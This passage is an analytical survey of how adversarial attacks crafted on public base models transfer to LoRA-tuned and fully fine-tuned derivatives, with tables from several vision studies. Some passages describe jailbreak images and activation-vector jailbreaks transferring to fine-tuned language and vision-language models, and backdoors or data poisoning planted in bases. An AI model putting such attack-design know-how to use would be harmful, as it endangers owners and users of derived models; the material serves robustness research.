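LoRA confines its change to a few directions in each weight matrix, so we might expect most attacks to miss them. If an attack changes the activations entering a layer with matrix W by η, the layer's output changes by Wη in the base and by Wη + BAη in the fine-tuned model, where BA is LoRA's update with its scaling constant folded into B. At rank 8, A has eight rows, so BAη depends only on the part of η in the span of those rows.

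If the layer is 768 wide and η is random, that part contains on average 8/768, or about 1%, of η's energy (its squared length). The adapter doesn't respond to the other 99%. At Llama-2-7B's width of 4,096, the share it responds to falls to 0.2%. By this argument, a LoRA derivative should react to an attack almost exactly as its base does.

The argument counts the directions in which the adapter acts and ignores how strongly it acts in them. For a random η of length one, the average energy of a delta's response is

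(Frobenius norm of the delta)² / width

Rank doesn't appear in this formula. A rank-8 delta acts on fewer directions than a full-rank delta with the same norm, but acts more strongly on each, and the two effects cancel on average. For the 4 × 4 matrices in the previous section, the average is 16 for the rank-one D₁ and 1 for the full-rank D₂. So even against random perturbations, LoRA preserves attacks better only if its delta is also smaller or its effects on later layers are weaker.

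Trained adapters and real attacks aren't random. Training adjusts the rows of A to detect activation patterns that matter for the new task, while the attacker searches for perturbations that the network responds to strongly. Both favour directions the network already uses, so the overlap could be far more than 1%. It could also be less than 1% if the new task relies on patterns the attack doesn't affect.

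An adapter can also turn the gradient in directions outside its own eight. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output in the base, and v′ the same gradient in the derivative. The gradient with respect to the layer's input then changes by

AᵀBᵀv′ + Wᵀ(v′ − v)

The term AᵀBᵀv′ lies within the adapter's eight directions, but Wᵀ(v′ − v) can point in any direction that W allows. This second term arises because the adapter changes the layer's output even for the original image, which changes the activations in every later layer and the gradients that come back from them. Adapters in those later layers add to the difference. A rank-8 update can therefore rotate the whole input gradient, so low rank alone doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer or that it will fail. If LoRA-tuned vision models prove more exposed than fully fine-tuned ones, the reason must be how training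 uses the available directions.

A theoretical comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning might seem to supply the missing guarantee. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. For a single adapted layer in a very wide network, LoRA's kernel equals that of full fine-tuning plus a term containing

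AᵀA − I

where I is the identity matrix. With the usual random initialisation, this matrix has eigenvalues of about −2/3 in the adapter's directions and −1 in all the others. (The theorem in the paper lists 1/3 and 0, which are the eigenvalues of AᵀA.) At the start of training, then, LoRA removes most of what the layer's own weights would contribute to learning.

That result is about poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. In experiments on a BERT language model, Liang and colleagues found LoRA more vulnerable than full fine-tuning to randomly flipped labels but more resistant to hidden triggers. They did not test inputs crafted against a finished model. A weaker kernel also does not necessarily mean a smaller final delta, since an owner can train with a higher learning rate. Liang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for full fine-tuning.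 Contrary to their theory, they found that the scale of the initial weights hardly affected poisoning, and they suggested that the kernel changes as the weights move during training.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The first-order account assumes a small perturbation. If the loss curves as the image changes, the error grows with the square of ε. For a multi-step attack, alignment also has to hold along the whole path, not just at the original image. Demontis and colleagues note that the linear formula can work for larger perturbations if the model's loss has little curvature. Nafez and colleagues argue that their noise is faint enough for first-order effects to dominate, but accept that the approximation doesn't fully describe large perturbations.

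Later theory brings curvature in explicitly. *TRS* (2021) proves that, for two smooth classifiers, the probability of transfer is at least

C − k√(1 − S)

S is the lowest cosine between the models' gradients over all inputs. C and k are positive and depend on the budget, the models' accuracy and their smoothness (how slowly their gradients change from one input to the next). The guarantee weakens as the models become less smooth. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a similar bound that rises with the smoothness of the source model. In these attacks the source is the public base, so before any owner fine-tunes it, its developers have already partly determined how well attacks will transfer.

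Under the same theory, a low cosine between two models' gradients does not guarantee that an attack on one will fail on the other. Two models can have perpendicular gradients at nearly every point while their decision boundaries lie close together, and a single perturbation can then cross both. *TRS* tests this on groups of digit classifiers that vote together. A 50-step white-box attack reduced the group's accuracy to zero when training had only pushed the members' gradients apart, but accuracy was 93% when training had also made the members smoother.

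An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel, so a gradient only helps them choose which word swaps to try. The formulas for g1·sign(g0) therefore don't give the effect of a jailbreak prompt. The margin argument still applies, though. A prompt that makes the base very likely to comply can keep working after a larger shift towards refusal than one that barely works.

For text, it is more useful to ask whether the two models still compute similar functions. Gupta and colleagues prove that an attack on the input transfers perfectly between two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal activations are arranged differently. An attack that adds a vector directly to the activations needs the arrangements to match. If one network's activations are a random rotation of the other's, the vector is as likely to help the target as to harm it, and at a width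 of 4,096 its effect is typically about 1% as large. In their experiments, jailbreaks made of trained vectors instead of words mostly failed to transfer between separate language models of equal width, but could transfer when the models' activations were closely aligned.

Fine-tuning starts from the base's own activations, so a derivative is much more likely than an unrelated model to be aligned in this way. This helps explain why label-free image attacks can work even when the owner has replaced the output head, which leaves g0 undefined for the derivative's task. Zheng and colleagues measured how far their attack displaced the base's activations, using the cosine similarity between the activations for the original and altered images. With three bases and derivatives fully fine-tuned on a ten-class image dataset, the attack succeeded more often on the derivative as this similarity fell.

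The first-order account still applies when the fine-tuned model has a new head, but it no longer guarantees that the attack will work. The fine-tuned model's gradient now depends on how the input moves the activations and on which activations the head uses, and an attacker can learn only the first of these from the base. Suppose an attack moves a pair of activations from (1, 1) to (5, 1). A head that relies on the first activation will probably fail, but the output of a head that uses only the second won't change. An attacker who doesn't know the head can improve the odds by changing many activations at once.

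## Are LoRA-tuned vision models more exposed than fully fine-tuned ones?

In two studies that sent the same altered images to LoRA-tuned and fully fine-tuned derivatives of the same base, the LoRA derivatives made more errors on average. The studies differ on how well full fine-tuning protects a model. Pulfer and colleagues found that it blocked most of the attack, whereas the best attack that Zheng and colleagues tried still caused errors on 93% of images. The low rank of a LoRA update isn't enough to predict greater exposure, because even a rank-8 update can change the direction of the whole input gradient.

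### Full fine-tuning on ImageNet stopped most attacks, and LoRA didn't

Pulfer and colleagues used three vision transformers trained on unlabeled images. MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, and MSN learned to give a partly hidden image the same representation as another view of that image. DINOv2 learned from a mix of similar tasks on a larger set of images.

They made two derivatives of each base, one by full fine-tuning and the other with a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices. They trained both on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. As a control, they trained a new linear head on the frozen base.

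Every attack was crafted on the frozen base. The label-free attack disrupts the base's final activations. The task-specific attack raises the error of the control classifier, so it uses the right set of labels but nothing from the fine-tuned models. The test images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet categories. The table gives accuracy under attack, so a low figure means a successful attack.

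| Attack | Base | Frozen base, new head | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| Label-free | MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| Label-free | MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| Label-free | Average | 5.4% | 13.3% | 88.1% |
| Task-specific | DINOv2 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Task-specific | MAE | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| Task-specific | MSN | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |
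| Task-specific | Average | 5.1% | 5.7% | 81.6% |

The paper gives accuracy on unaltered images for the frozen bases (90.5% for DINOv2, 71.5% for MAE and 85.8% for MSN) but not for the fine-tuned derivatives. If we measure an attack by how much it lowers accuracy, the base figures still let us put limits on how much of each attack survived fine-tuning.

The label-free attack on DINOv2 cut the frozen base's accuracy from 90.5% to 0.2%, a drop of 90.3 points. The LoRA derivative scored 10.4% under the same attack. If LoRA training didn't lower clean accuracy below the base's 90.5%, the attack cost it at least 80.1 points, or 89% of the base's drop. The fully fine-tuned derivative still scored 92.4% under attack. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, it lost at most 7.6 points, or 8% of the base's drop.

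Across all three bases and both attacks, at least 86% of the damage carried over to the LoRA derivatives and at most 35% to the fully fine-tuned ones. The missing clean accuracies can't explain a gap this large.

Knowing the task helped the attacker only a little. LoRA derivatives kept 5.7% accuracy under the task-specific attack and 13.3% under the label-free one, while fully fine-tuned derivatives kept 81.6% and 88.1%, respectively.

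### On smaller datasets, the strongest attack broke nearly everything

Zheng and colleagues published a broader comparison in 2024. They used three base models, MAE, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and AugReg, which was trained on labelled images. They tuned each base on ten datasets with three methods, producing 90 derivatives. The datasets included everyday objects (CIFAR-10), car models, pet breeds and street-view house numbers (SVHN). The methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer, which runs small trained networks alongside the frozen MLP blocks.

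They tried three attacks, each changing any pixel by at most 10 grey levels. PAP adds the same precomputed pattern to every image. NRDM alters each image separately to disrupt the base's activations at one fixed layer. Their own attack, DTA, also alters each image separately, but it focuses on the layers whose activations it can displace furthest.

The table shows error rates averaged over the three bases and ten datasets. The bottom row shows the average error rate without an attack, calculated from the clean accuracies in the paper's appendix.

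| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| NRDM | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| PAP | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| None | 14.2% | 14.2% | 16.1% |

Zheng and colleagues count ordinary errors, shown in the bottom row, as attack successes. The LoRA and fully fine-tuned derivatives had the same ordinary error rate, so these errors can't explain the average gap between them. The AdaptFormer derivatives' ordinary error rate was 1.9 points higher, which is small compared with their 15.8-point higher attack success rate under PAP.

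The attacks are probably a little weaker in practice than the absolute figures suggest, because Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of each attack and reported the best result. An attacker who gets no feedback from the derivative model couldn't do that.

### Ceilings hide most of the gap

Under DTA, the LoRA derivatives' error rate was on average only 2.1 points higher than the fully fine-tuned derivatives'. Nearly all of that difference comes from two of the 30 base-dataset pairings, both with DINO as the base. In those two, the LoRA derivative's error rate was 40.9 points higher on SVHN and 15.5 points higher on CIFAR-10. Over the other 28 pairings, the average difference was a quarter of a point.

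The LoRA derivative did worse than the fully fine-tuned one in 20 pairings and better in nine, with one tie. One of the nine was AugReg on SVHN, where the error rate was 89.9% after full fine-tuning and 81.6% after LoRA. From the DTA results alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

But most of these derivatives had almost no accuracy left to lose. A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common categories is wrong 90% of the time, and among 37 pet breeds it is wrong 97.3% of the time. MAE's derivatives under DTA came very close to both figures:

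| Dataset | Random guessing | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| Pets (37 categories) | 97.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

An attack can push the error rate above that of guessing, but a label-free attack has no particular way to do so. It destroys the information the classifier needs, and once that information is gone, two derivatives will look equally exposed whatever their deltas.

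Weaker attacks can show larger differences between the tuning methods. With DINO as the base, PAP raised the average error rate by 11 points for fully fine-tuned models, 36 for LoRA models and 41 for AdaptFormer models, compared with their error rates without an attack. With AugReg as the base, the increases were 21, 30 and 30 points. The MAE results don't separate the methods, because PAP raised the error rate to about 95% for all three.

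The widest gap of all is in the derivatives of DINO tuned on SVHN:

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 37.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| NRDM | 13.7% | 62.6% | 85.2% |
| PAP | 5.4% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| None | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

PAP barely affected the fully fine-tuned derivative but reduced the LoRA derivative's accuracy almost to chance, although the two were about equally accurate on unaltered images. This result comes from one base and one dataset. The gap may be so wide because house numbers look little like the photographs DINO was trained on. If so, full fine-tuning would have had to rebuild many of DINO's features, while the LoRA derivative learned to read digits from features that remained easy to disrupt. Zheng and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

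Another way to get below the ceiling is to start from a more robust base. Zheng and colleagues used an XCiT model that its developers had pretrained on adversarial images with changes of up to 8 grey levels. All the attacks were much less effective on models derived from it, with error rates below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. The LoRA derivatives' error rate was still almost 10 points higher, although the two kinds of derivative had similar clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues left AdaptFormer out of the main analysis because it performed poorly on this base.

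Their explanation is that adapters leave more of the base's features in place. To check, they fed the same images to each base and its derivatives and compared the activations at layer 8. LoRA and AdaptFormer derivatives resembled the base more closely than fully fine-tuned ones did. The resemblance was also greater on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests that fine-tuning preserved the responses the attack exploits.

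This fits the error rates, but it doesn't show that low rank is the cause. Neither study reports how far any derivative's weights moved from the base, so the LoRA derivatives' weights may just have moved less. The AdaptFormer results are another reason for doubt, because AdaptFormer makes no low-rank updates to the base's matrices, yet its derivatives were on average at least as exposed as LoRA's.

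### Why full fine-tuning protected in one study and not in the other

The comparison below restates the label-free results of Pulfer and colleagues as error rates to show where the conflict lies. For Zheng and colleagues, it uses the DTA results.

| | Pulfer and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | ViT-Base | ViT-Base |
| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet, 1.28 million images | Ten datasets, the largest with about 76,000 images |
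| Cap on each pixel's change | 8 grey levels | 10 grey levels |
| Typical change per pixel | 2.6 grey levels | Probably 6 to 10 grey levels |
| Layers attacked | The last | Chosen for each image |
| Error rate after LoRA | 87% | 95% |
| Error rate after full fine-tuning | 12% | 93% |

The studies' LoRA results nearly agree, so whatever separates the studies must greatly affect fully fine-tuned derivatives but barely affect LoRA ones. That rules out ordinary errors, which averaged only 14% in the study with the higher error rates. Ceiling effects explain why DTA shows a small gap between the methods, but not why Pulfer and colleagues' fully fine-tuned derivatives kept 88% accuracy. Three possible explanations remain.

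**Size of the perturbation.** The similar caps of 8 and 10 are misleading. Pulfer and colleagues also fixed the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures the overall distortion of an image in decibels. It converts to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel:

typical change = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

The PSNR target of 40 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 grey levels. Changing every pixel by the full 8 levels allowed would give a PSNR of about 30 decibels, so the PSNR target was much stricter than the 8-level limit.

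Zheng and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at 10 levels but did not fix the typical change. Their attack starts from random noise spread evenly between −10 and 10, which has a typical size of 5.8 levels, and then pushes the changes towards those limits. The typical change was therefore probably between 6 and 10 levels, two to four times as large as in the other study.

Perturbation size could explain why only the fully fine-tuned results differ. A larger perturbation can make up for poor alignment between the base model's gradients and the fine-tuned model's, but with LoRA the gradients may be so well aligned that a small perturbation is enough.

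Allowing changes of up to 10 levels isn't enough by itself, though. PAP had the same cap, and DINO's fully fine-tuned derivatives still averaged an error rate of only 23%. Pulfer and colleagues also tested transfer between separately pretrained bases with more distortion, crafting label-free attacks on a base called iBOT at 32 decibels, a typical change of 6.4 levels. With ordinary gradient steps, these attacks left DINOv2 with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% on clean images. SIA, a method designed for transfer, reduced accuracy to 39.2% with the same amount of distortion. They didn't repeat this test on fine-tuned derivatives, but transfer between unrelated bases should be harder than transfer from a base to its own derivative.

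**Design of the attack.** The choice of attack can change the error rate greatly, even when the fine-tuned model and the perturbation cap stay the same. In results from Zheng and colleagues on MAE fully fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, NRDM produced an error rate of 33% and DTA produced 90%. An experimenter who used only NRDM would have reported that full fine-tuning gave substantial protection.

Part of the difference comes from which layer was attacked. Zheng and colleagues could displace activations most easily in the first three layers of MAE, the seventh to ninth of DINO, and the last two of AugReg. NRDM attacked the eighth layer of all three.

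Pulfer and colleagues attacked the last layer, which is a sensible choice against an untuned model. When they tried each layer of a small frozen DINOv2 in turn, disrupting the image patches at the last layer left a classifier with 0.1% accuracy, compared with 72.6% at the fifth. But the best layer for attacking the base may not be the best for attacking a derivative, particularly if full fine-tuning changes the last layers most. Their last-layer attack did work on LoRA derivatives, so the choice of layer can explain the conflict only together with a large delta.

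Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, found that attack design mattered even more in Qwen2-VL, a public model that answers questions about images. They fully fine-tuned it on 3,927 examples of safe behaviour. Ordinary jailbreak images crafted on the base model succeeded against it 80–99% of the time, but never against the fine-tuned models. An attack designed to survive fine-tuning succeeded 96.4% of the time against the fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights and 86.5% against the one with 7 billion.

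The ordinary images still did poorly without a limit on pixel changes, which is further evidence that the size of the changes isn't the only factor. These attacks are harder than causing a misclassification, because Wang and colleagues count a success only when the reply contains a particular phrase. The stronger attack also adds an instruction to the text prompt, but that instruction alone succeeded less than 6% of the time on the fully fine-tuned models, so most of the effect depends on the image.

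**Amount of fine-tuning.** ImageNet has about 17 times as many training images as the largest of the ten datasets that Zheng and colleagues used, and more data usually means more updates. Full fine-tuning can keep moving the weights away from the base as training continues, while the LoRA rank limits how an adapter can change them. This too would make the results conflict only on full fine-tuning.

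The papers don't give enough information to check this, since neither reports the learning rates or the number of passes over the data. Zheng and colleagues also don't give their LoRA rank, so their adapters may have been larger or smaller than the rank-8 ones in the other study.

One result hints that full fine-tuning on ImageNet changed the models considerably. The fully fine-tuned MAE derivative kept 87.3% accuracy under the label-free attack, while the frozen MAE with a new head reached only 71.5% on unaltered images. But we would expect this from any successful fine-tuning of MAE, and it doesn't show whether a shorter run would have protected the model less.

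Across the ten datasets, the number of training images doesn't predict protection. SVHN and the food dataset have about the same number, but for DINO after full fine-tuning, DTA's error rate was 37% on SVHN and 99% on food. These two datasets aren't fully comparable either, because the food dataset has 101 categories and SVHN has ten, and errors are easier to cause with more categories.

For *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public bases on four datasets, each with at most 50,000 training images. They tuned every weight in some classifiers and trained only new final layers on top of a frozen base in others.

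Attacks crafted on stand-in classifiers fine-tuned from the same base worked nearly as well as white-box attacks when the target's base was frozen, but were much weaker against fully fine-tuned targets. A label-free attack crafted on the base alone remained effective against both kinds of target.

That label-free attack is nearly the same as the one Pulfer and colleagues used. Both take repeated gradient steps to reduce the cosine similarity between the base's final activations for the original and altered images. Pulfer and colleagues first subtract an average activation, but in their tests on frozen bases this changed accuracy under attack by no more than three points. So nearly the same attack failed against models fully fine-tuned on ImageNet but worked against those fully fine-tuned on smaller datasets.

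This weakens the idea that attacking the last layer explains the conflict, and leaves the amount of fine-tuning and the size of the perturbation as stronger explanations. It isn't decisive, because most of the bases that Arakelyan and colleagues used were older convolutional networks rather than transformers, and their success rates count ordinary errors as successful attacks.

Full fine-tuning doesn't always need a large dataset to block an attack. Safety-tuning Qwen2-VL on fewer than 4,000 examples stopped ordinary attack images completely.

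The published data can't separate these three explanations, which may all be partly right. A fairly small experiment could do so by fine-tuning one base on ImageNet and on a small dataset, with both methods, and attacking all four derivatives with DTA and with the last-layer attack at typical changes of 2.6 and 6.4 grey levels. It would also need white-box attacks on the derivatives. Neither study reports any, so we can't tell whether the fully fine-tuned ImageNet derivatives had become harder to attack in general or only through the base.

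For an owner, the evidence about LoRA is more dependable than the evidence about full fine-tuning. A rank-8 adapter gave almost no protection, even against small perturbations. Averaged over the bases, every attack in both studies caused more errors in LoRA derivatives than in fully fine-tuned ones, although for AugReg alone the order reversed by less than a point under DTA and NRDM. Full fine-tuning protected well against some attacks but hardly at all against others, and an owner can't choose which attack will be used.

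### Larger and more specialised models

The direct comparison still rests on these two studies, both with models of about 85 million weights. Zheng and colleagues tested other sizes of AugReg only with full fine-tuning. DTA's average error rate over four datasets fell from 93% on the small version to 75% on the large one (about 300 million weights), so larger models may gain more from full fine-tuning. But this comparison looks less reliable than the rest, because its figures for the middle-sized model don't match the main results for the same base. For example, its error rate on SVHN is 71% instead of 90%.

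Many larger systems use public image encoders such as CLIP, which links images to text. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) disrupted classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation by attacking CLIP and other vision transformers. *PA-Attack* (2026) reports an average score reduction of 75.1% from attacks on encoders that several vision-language models share. These results confirm that a weakness in a shared encoder can affect many tasks and models, but they don't measure how LoRA or full fine-tuning changes that effect.

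Closer evidence on adapters comes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in images. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked a LoRA-tuned derivative that outlines organs in CT scans. Its owners had trained a new decoder, the part that draws the outlines, so the attacker knew only the image encoder's public base.

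With pixel changes capped at 10 grey levels, a standard attack reduced the overlap between the derivative's outlines and the correct ones from 81.9 to 40.8 out of 100. An attack designed to tolerate gradient differences between the base and the derivative reduced it to 5.2. Attack design can therefore matter for LoRA as well, and testing with only a standard attack would have greatly understated this derivative's exposure.

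Two other derivatives, both with inserted adapters, also failed. One finds camouflaged animals and objects in ordinary photographs. On its largest test set, the standard attack cut its score for similarity to the correct outline from 0.883 to 0.372, and the stronger attack cut it only slightly further, to 0.360. The other finds shadows. Its error score rose from 1.4 to 4.3 under the standard attack and to 12.5 under the stronger one.

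Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Photographs of camouflaged objects resemble SAM's original training images, so fine-tuning had less to change, while CT scans and shadow detection are further from what SAM learned. If they are right, training even a small adapter on an unusual enough task can change a model enough to weaken an ordinary attack. But the CT derivative also used a smaller encoder and a different kind of adapter from the other two, so the task isn't the only possible reason. The study included no fully fine-tuned derivative for comparison.

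The newest evidence comes from robot controllers, many of which are public vision-language models fine-tuned to output movements instead of text. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) crafted patches on the public bases and placed them in a simulated camera's view, covering 5% of the image. The table gives the share of tasks that each controller completed. The random patch shows how much damage comes from just covering part of the view.

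| Controller | Public base | No patch | Random patch | Patch crafted on the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

The crafted patches lowered OpenVLA's score by 16 points more than a random patch did, and UniVLA's by 22. They had almost no extra effect on π0.5. Pang and colleagues point out that training π0.5 updated a large fraction of its base's weights, which would fit the pattern Pulfer and colleagues found.

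They also suggest that π0.5 may smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the robot's arm, because it generates movements by refining a noisy plan over many steps. It also sees through two cameras, although the attackers put a patch in both views. The random patch barely affected it, so π0.5 seems hard to disturb with any patch, regardless of how fine-tuning changed its base. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, someone would have to train two copies of the same controller from the same base, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, and test the same patches on both.

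## Does it matter which layers or modules are trained?

An owner can avoid retraining every weight by training only a new head, freezing just the early layers, or adding small modules in chosen places. The choice affects transfer attacks because a frozen layer produces the same output in the derivative as in the base, provided every layer before it is frozen too. An attacker can therefore run an image through the public base and know exactly what the private model will compute before the first trained or added module.

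### From a new head to a fully trained network

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, built an attack on this fact. Suppose the owner froze the first K layers. The attacker takes a source image x, such as a photograph of one person, and a target image t, a photograph of someone else. The attacker then looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖T(x′) − T(t)‖, subject to d(x, x′) < P

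T gives the base's activations at layer K, d measures visible distortion and P is the distortion budget. If the activations matched perfectly, the fine-tuned model would give x′ and t the same label, whatever the owner had trained after layer K. The budget usually rules out a perfect match, so the attacker gets as close as possible.

They tried this on four classifiers, using only images that each classifier had labelled correctly. A targeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs the target's label, and an untargeted one if it outputs any wrong label.

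| Task | Base | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Attacks succeed less often as the owner trains more layers, but the four models also differ in task, distortion budget and, in most cases, base model. When fewer layers are frozen, the attacker must match activations at an earlier layer, which is harder. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and a faint perturbation can't easily turn one face's edges into another's.

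That effect was large in the face model. Attacks aimed at layer 10 or earlier succeeded only 1.2% of the time, even though layer 10 was frozen and therefore identical to the base's. Attacks aimed at layer 13 or later succeeded at least 88.4% of the time. The lower success rate of targeted attacks on the traffic-sign model may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of matching layer 10 as to the six layers the owner trained. Training those six layers hardly reduced the success of untargeted attacks.

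Even training every layer doesn't guarantee protection. Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial that builds a classifier for ants and bees from a ResNet18 base. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they trained only the head and 87.4% when they trained every layer. They think the full fine-tuning barely changed the weights because it lasted only 25 passes over the data at a low learning rate.

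Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, compared the methods more cleanly, using one ResNet18 base and the same five datasets for each. Their attack comes from *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* and needs only the base. It drives one activation in the base's second-to-last layer to a very high value and the others towards zero. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified once attacked. "Tethered" refers to DELTA, which trains every layer but penalises activations that differ from the base's.

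| Dataset | New head only | All layers, tethered | All layers | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 96.1% | 95.7% | 89.4% | 6.0% |
| Birds | 96.5% | 58.8% | 50.3% | 6.1% |
| Human actions | 92.5% | 93.5% | 73.8% | 5.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 89.0% | 79.7% | 54.8% | 6.7% |
| Flowers | 86.4% | 43.7% | 14.1% | 3.0% |
| Average | 92.1% | 74.3% | 56.5% | 5.5% |

The stated perturbation budget is 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the limits in the comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning. But the same images rarely fooled networks that Chin and colleagues had trained from scratch, so the size of the perturbation alone can't explain the results in the other columns.

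Training all the layers reduced the attack's success by 7 points on dogs and 72 on flowers. The reductions were largest on flowers and birds, where training all the layers also improved ordinary accuracy the most. On dogs, it made accuracy slightly worse. The base was trained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds, so fine-tuning probably had little to change.

The tasks that need the least retraining seem to leave the derivative most exposed, but owners who train more layers just for protection can lose accuracy. The face recogniser of Wang and colleagues was 98.55% accurate when they trained only a new head and 75.85% accurate after full fine-tuning, because they had too few photographs to train all the layers well. Training more layers did help their traffic-sign classifier, which was 62.51% accurate when they trained only the head and 96.16% accurate when they trained the last six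 layers.

A completely frozen base also makes it easier to identify which base the owner used. For each candidate base, the attacker crafts an image that reduces the activations just before the head to zero. If the guess is right, the fine-tuned model's output consists only of the head's biases, which are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the outputs are the same. The coefficient was below 0.06 for the right base and above 0.44 for every wrong one. The test failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose owners had trained more than the head.

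### The same frozen layers can look safe or exposed

The results above come from attacks on internal activations. Attacks on the base's own classifier do much worse, even when the derivative shares nearly all the base's layers. Wang and colleagues used a strong white-box attack to make the bases misclassify images, and fewer than 0.3% of those images fooled the derivatives. *Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) reports a similar result for three standard attacks, whose success rates mostly fell from almost 100% on the base to about 2% on the derivative. An attack on the activations of the last shared layer succeeded almost 100% of the time.

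One reason these attacks can fail on the derivative is that the owner has replaced the head, and with it the decision boundary the attack was meant to cross. Another is probably their small margin. Some of them look for the smallest change that fools the base, so even a slight shift in the model can undo them. A test that uses only such attacks could therefore find almost no retained success in a derivative that is highly vulnerable to other attacks.

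The choice of which layers to train matters much more for attacks on planted weaknesses than for attacks on ordinary ones. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) studied backdoors that an attacker hides at a chosen layer of the base before releasing it. The backdoors' success rate fell to zero when the owner trained any earlier layer. Attacks on ordinary weaknesses can survive more training. The one Chin and colleagues used still worked more than half the time, on average, after full fine-tuning.

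Zhang and colleagues found that an attack using labels can also work when every layer is fine-tuned, if the base and derivative have similar tasks. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then fine-tuned it on 74 images of handwritten digits from USPS. They attacked with a single gradient step of about 16 grey levels, again counting only images that the derivative had classified correctly.

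Attacks crafted on the base reduced the derivative's accuracy to 17.53%. When the two networks shared no training, accuracy stayed above 80% under the same kind of attack. The attack from the base lowered accuracy slightly more than a white-box attack on the derivative itself, but the white-box attack took only one step, so it is a weak baseline.

With so few images, fine-tuning may not have changed the network much. The similarity of the two digit sets also seems to matter. For derivatives trained on MNIST, attacks transferred better from a USPS base than from one trained on photographs of house numbers, although both bases were trained on 5,000 images.

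### Early layers change least, but that isn't the whole explanation

In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) measured how much each layer changes when fine-tuning can alter any layer, using the Frobenius norm of the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. They found that later layers changed more in two convolutional networks and in the vision transformer MAE.

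The published curves are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they show which layers changed more but not by what percentage. The norms also aren't divided by the number of weights in each layer, and in networks like these the later layers have many more weights. The pattern is more convincing for MAE, whose layers are all the same size.

Their attack aims at the part that changes least. It searches for one perturbation δ that maximises the average, over many ImageNet photographs x, of

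‖f(x + δ)‖²

where f gives the activations of the first layer. The result inflates those activations until they drown out the useful features of any image to which the attacker adds it. This is the attack that Zheng and colleagues later tested under the name PAP. A fuller version also crafts δ on random noise, so that it depends less on the typical brightness and contrast of ImageNet.

The table shows average error rates on ten datasets after fine-tuning, with changes to each pixel capped at about 13 grey levels. The rates include errors the models would make without an attack. Brightening every pixel by the maximum amount gave error rates of about 13% on models fine-tuned from the first three bases.

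| Base | Best earlier attack | First-layer attack | First-layer attack with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 77.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet101 | 59.3% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet50 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 77.8% |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | 89.1% | 81.0% | 93.6% |
| MoCo, ResNet50 | 54.3% | 53.9% | 59.7% |

The plain first-layer attack beat every earlier method on three bases but not on CLIP or MoCo. Attacking the second layer as well raised the average error rate on all five bases, including from 81.0% to 91.4% on CLIP. But when Ban and Dong also targeted the last three of the five blocks in the SimCLRv2 ResNet50, the error rate fell slightly, and when they weighted those blocks heavily, it fell from 72.6% to 62.4%.

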